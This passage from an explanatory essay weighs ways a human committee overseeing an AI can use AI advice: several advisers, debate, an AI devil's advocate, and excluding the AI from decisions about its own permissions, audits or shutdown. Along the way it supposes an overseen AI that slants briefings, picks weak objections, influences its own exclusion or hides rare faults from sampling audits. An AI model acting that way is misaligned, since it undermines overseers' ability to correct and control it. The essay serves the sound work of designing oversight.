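The committee could also ask several AIs for advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people, who each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple statistical model, that was right exactly 70 percent of the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations that came with the advice.

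Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. For incomes, people were right 73.7 percent of the time with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one. For speed dating, the median scores were 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. Five advisers were no better than three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. But the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped, and people didn't always follow the majority.

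People found unanimous advice hard to resist even when it was wrong. The table shows how often people in groups with three advisers kept a correct first answer when most or all of the advisers opposed it.

| Prediction | All three advisers wrong | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Speed dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter among five advisers also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and speed-dating tasks. When the advisers split three to two, seeing their advice didn't make people significantly more accurate on any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion.

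The experiment didn't assign dissent at random. Advisers disagreed when a case was hard, and unanimous advice was usually right, so people had some reason to trust it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a committee should add a dissenting AI to every panel. A committee that uses several AIs should still examine their reasons closely when they all agree, because models' errors are often correlated.

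### Debate

Two AIs could instead argue for opposite sides, with the committee as judge. Researchers proposed this method, known as debate, in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Debate could also help with briefings that are true but one-sided. If one AI opened with the nine-day delay, an AI arguing against expansion would have a strong reason to mention the four hundred repairs completed promptly.

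In the study of COVID-19 claims, people's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after they watched and questioned two AI debaters. With a single AI adviser, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used a newer model and less familiar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 50 percent. But the people who read debates started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may reflect an unlucky start.

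In both experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a real adviser would presumably be right more often. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people reached the right answer in 84 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for it and in 37 percent when the adviser argued for the wrong one. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have led to better judgements than the debates did. Debate is therefore most useful when the committee has a particular reason to doubt the AI, as it does when the decision affects the AI's own permissions.

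Carro and colleagues also looked at how a group should decide after reading a debate. When they combined people's separate answers by majority vote, debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Some of the same people had also discussed the question after the debate, but their individual accuracy stayed at about 62 percent.

In an experiment, AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, but in panels of seven drawn from several models, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. This is weak evidence that human committees should vote without pressing for agreement first.

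Another AI may be a poor substitute for busy members as a judge of the debates. When the AI judges in the same study started without any assigned beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the five commercial models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in 14 of 20 setups, at least 70 percent of AI judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. Such errors would be especially bad when the committee is deciding whether to expand an AI's permissions. If a committee does use a weaker AI as a judge, letting the first speaker answer its critic may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), doing so helped a weakened judge almost match a stronger one that had heard no answer.

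Debaters can exploit human judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges sided with debaters whose arguments played on a known bias in human reasoning. Of the 13 written explanations that alluded to a bias, 8 came from judges who had still chosen the debater exploiting one. Judges who looked for inconsistencies in the arguments seemed to do better, but only eight judges did this.

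Someone also has to choose the question being debated. If the two AIs argue about whether to expand the overseen AI's permissions or pause it, neither has much reason to argue for keeping the current permissions. A committee with three options would need three debaters or a series of debates, and for a series it would have to choose the order.

### An assigned dissenter

A committee can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever it seems likely to decide. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research showing that the objections can seem insincere and that the person who makes them may become less welcome in the group. An AI has no standing to lose, so it might play the part more easily.

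*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from another AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. This advice was right 66 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time for Black defendants with few previous offences. Most groups also had the devil's advocate, which was based on GPT-3.5. Depending on the group, it challenged either the first AI's advice or the majority's opinion, and either asked a few questions at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion.

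Only the version of the devil's advocate that kept challenging the AI's advice made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The result only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and testing four versions made it more likely that at least one would do so by chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, which is the problem an oversight committee would most want to solve.

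Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than people without a devil's advocate did. A committee that judged the arrangement by how members felt might abandon a version that worked. The devil's advocate did sometimes repeat itself, though, and some people stopped paying attention to it. A more capable model would probably make better objections.

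If the committee wants a dissenter, that person should probably challenge the AI's briefing, since challenging the majority's opinion had no clear effect in this experiment. The overseen AI shouldn't play the part, because it could choose objections that are easy to answer. A member who really disagrees would be better than an assigned dissenter. Eve would argue for a pause without being assigned to, but she may need some staff time to prepare her case.

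### Leaving the AI out of decisions about itself

Judges and company directors normally step aside when they have a personal interest in a decision. A committee voting on an AI's permissions, audits or shutdown could apply the same rule to the AI. The AI wouldn't write the briefing, draft the options, run the discussion or take the minutes.

The AI could still appear as a witness. The committee's staff would write the questions, the AI would answer them in writing, and members would discuss the answers without it. The AI could also volunteer a warning, as long as it went to every member. No experiments have tested this arrangement with AI, but the Gujarat reform offers a rough parallel. The plants still let auditors in to take samples, and lost only the power to choose and pay them.

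It isn't always clear which decisions are about the AI. A vote on hiring two more engineers to review its changes would look like an ordinary staffing question, but it might affect the AI's work as much as a vote on its permissions. If the AI chose which decisions it could help with, it would have some control over its own exclusion. The committee should keep a list of subjects the AI is excluded from and let any member add a decision to it.

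### What the committee would lose

The case against strong separation is that a committee may understand too little to oversee the AI without its help. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard two-choice questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. Those who didn't see the arguments were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than GPT-3.5 alone, at 75 percent. Those who did were right 73 percent of the time, and the difference from GPT-3.5's score could be due to chance. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting all of GPT-3.5's answers.

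An earlier study found that people working with an AI did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people did best on factual questions when they talked to the AI least. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew the answers to and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This approach stops working once the AI knows more than they do about everything, because their own judgement then adds nothing.

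The amount of the AI's work to check is another problem. Suppose the committee's staff can read 2,000 randomly chosen decisions a month. They would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects one decision in a thousand, but only a 2 percent chance for a fault that affects one in 100,000. If the AI makes a billion decisions a month, as Anthropic's agents did in August 2026, the rarer fault would occur 10,000 times a month. An AI that searched every record could find it easily.

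The committee could use the AI to look for rare faults, and draw random samples itself to estimate how common ordinary faults are. Staff can confirm that a fault the AI reports is real, so the committee could benefit from the AI's examples without trusting how it chose them. Staff would find it much harder to confirm a report that there were no other faults.

Separation also sacrifices less accuracy if it applies only to a few decisions. Suppose 95 of the committee's next 100 decisions are ordinary and 5 concern the AI's own permissions. Suppose also that the AI's advice is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 60 percent of the time on its permissions, while the committee alone would be right 76 percent of the time on both. If members followed the AI on everything, they could expect to be right 88.5 times. They could expect to be right 76 times if they excluded it from everything,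 and 89.3 times if they excluded it only from the five decisions about its permissions.

The gain in the last case looks small, but those five decisions may matter more than all the others. The gain also depends on the committee having other sources. If members without the AI did no better than a coin toss, excluding it from the five decisions would make them slightly worse, so the committee should hire its own staff before it excludes the AI.
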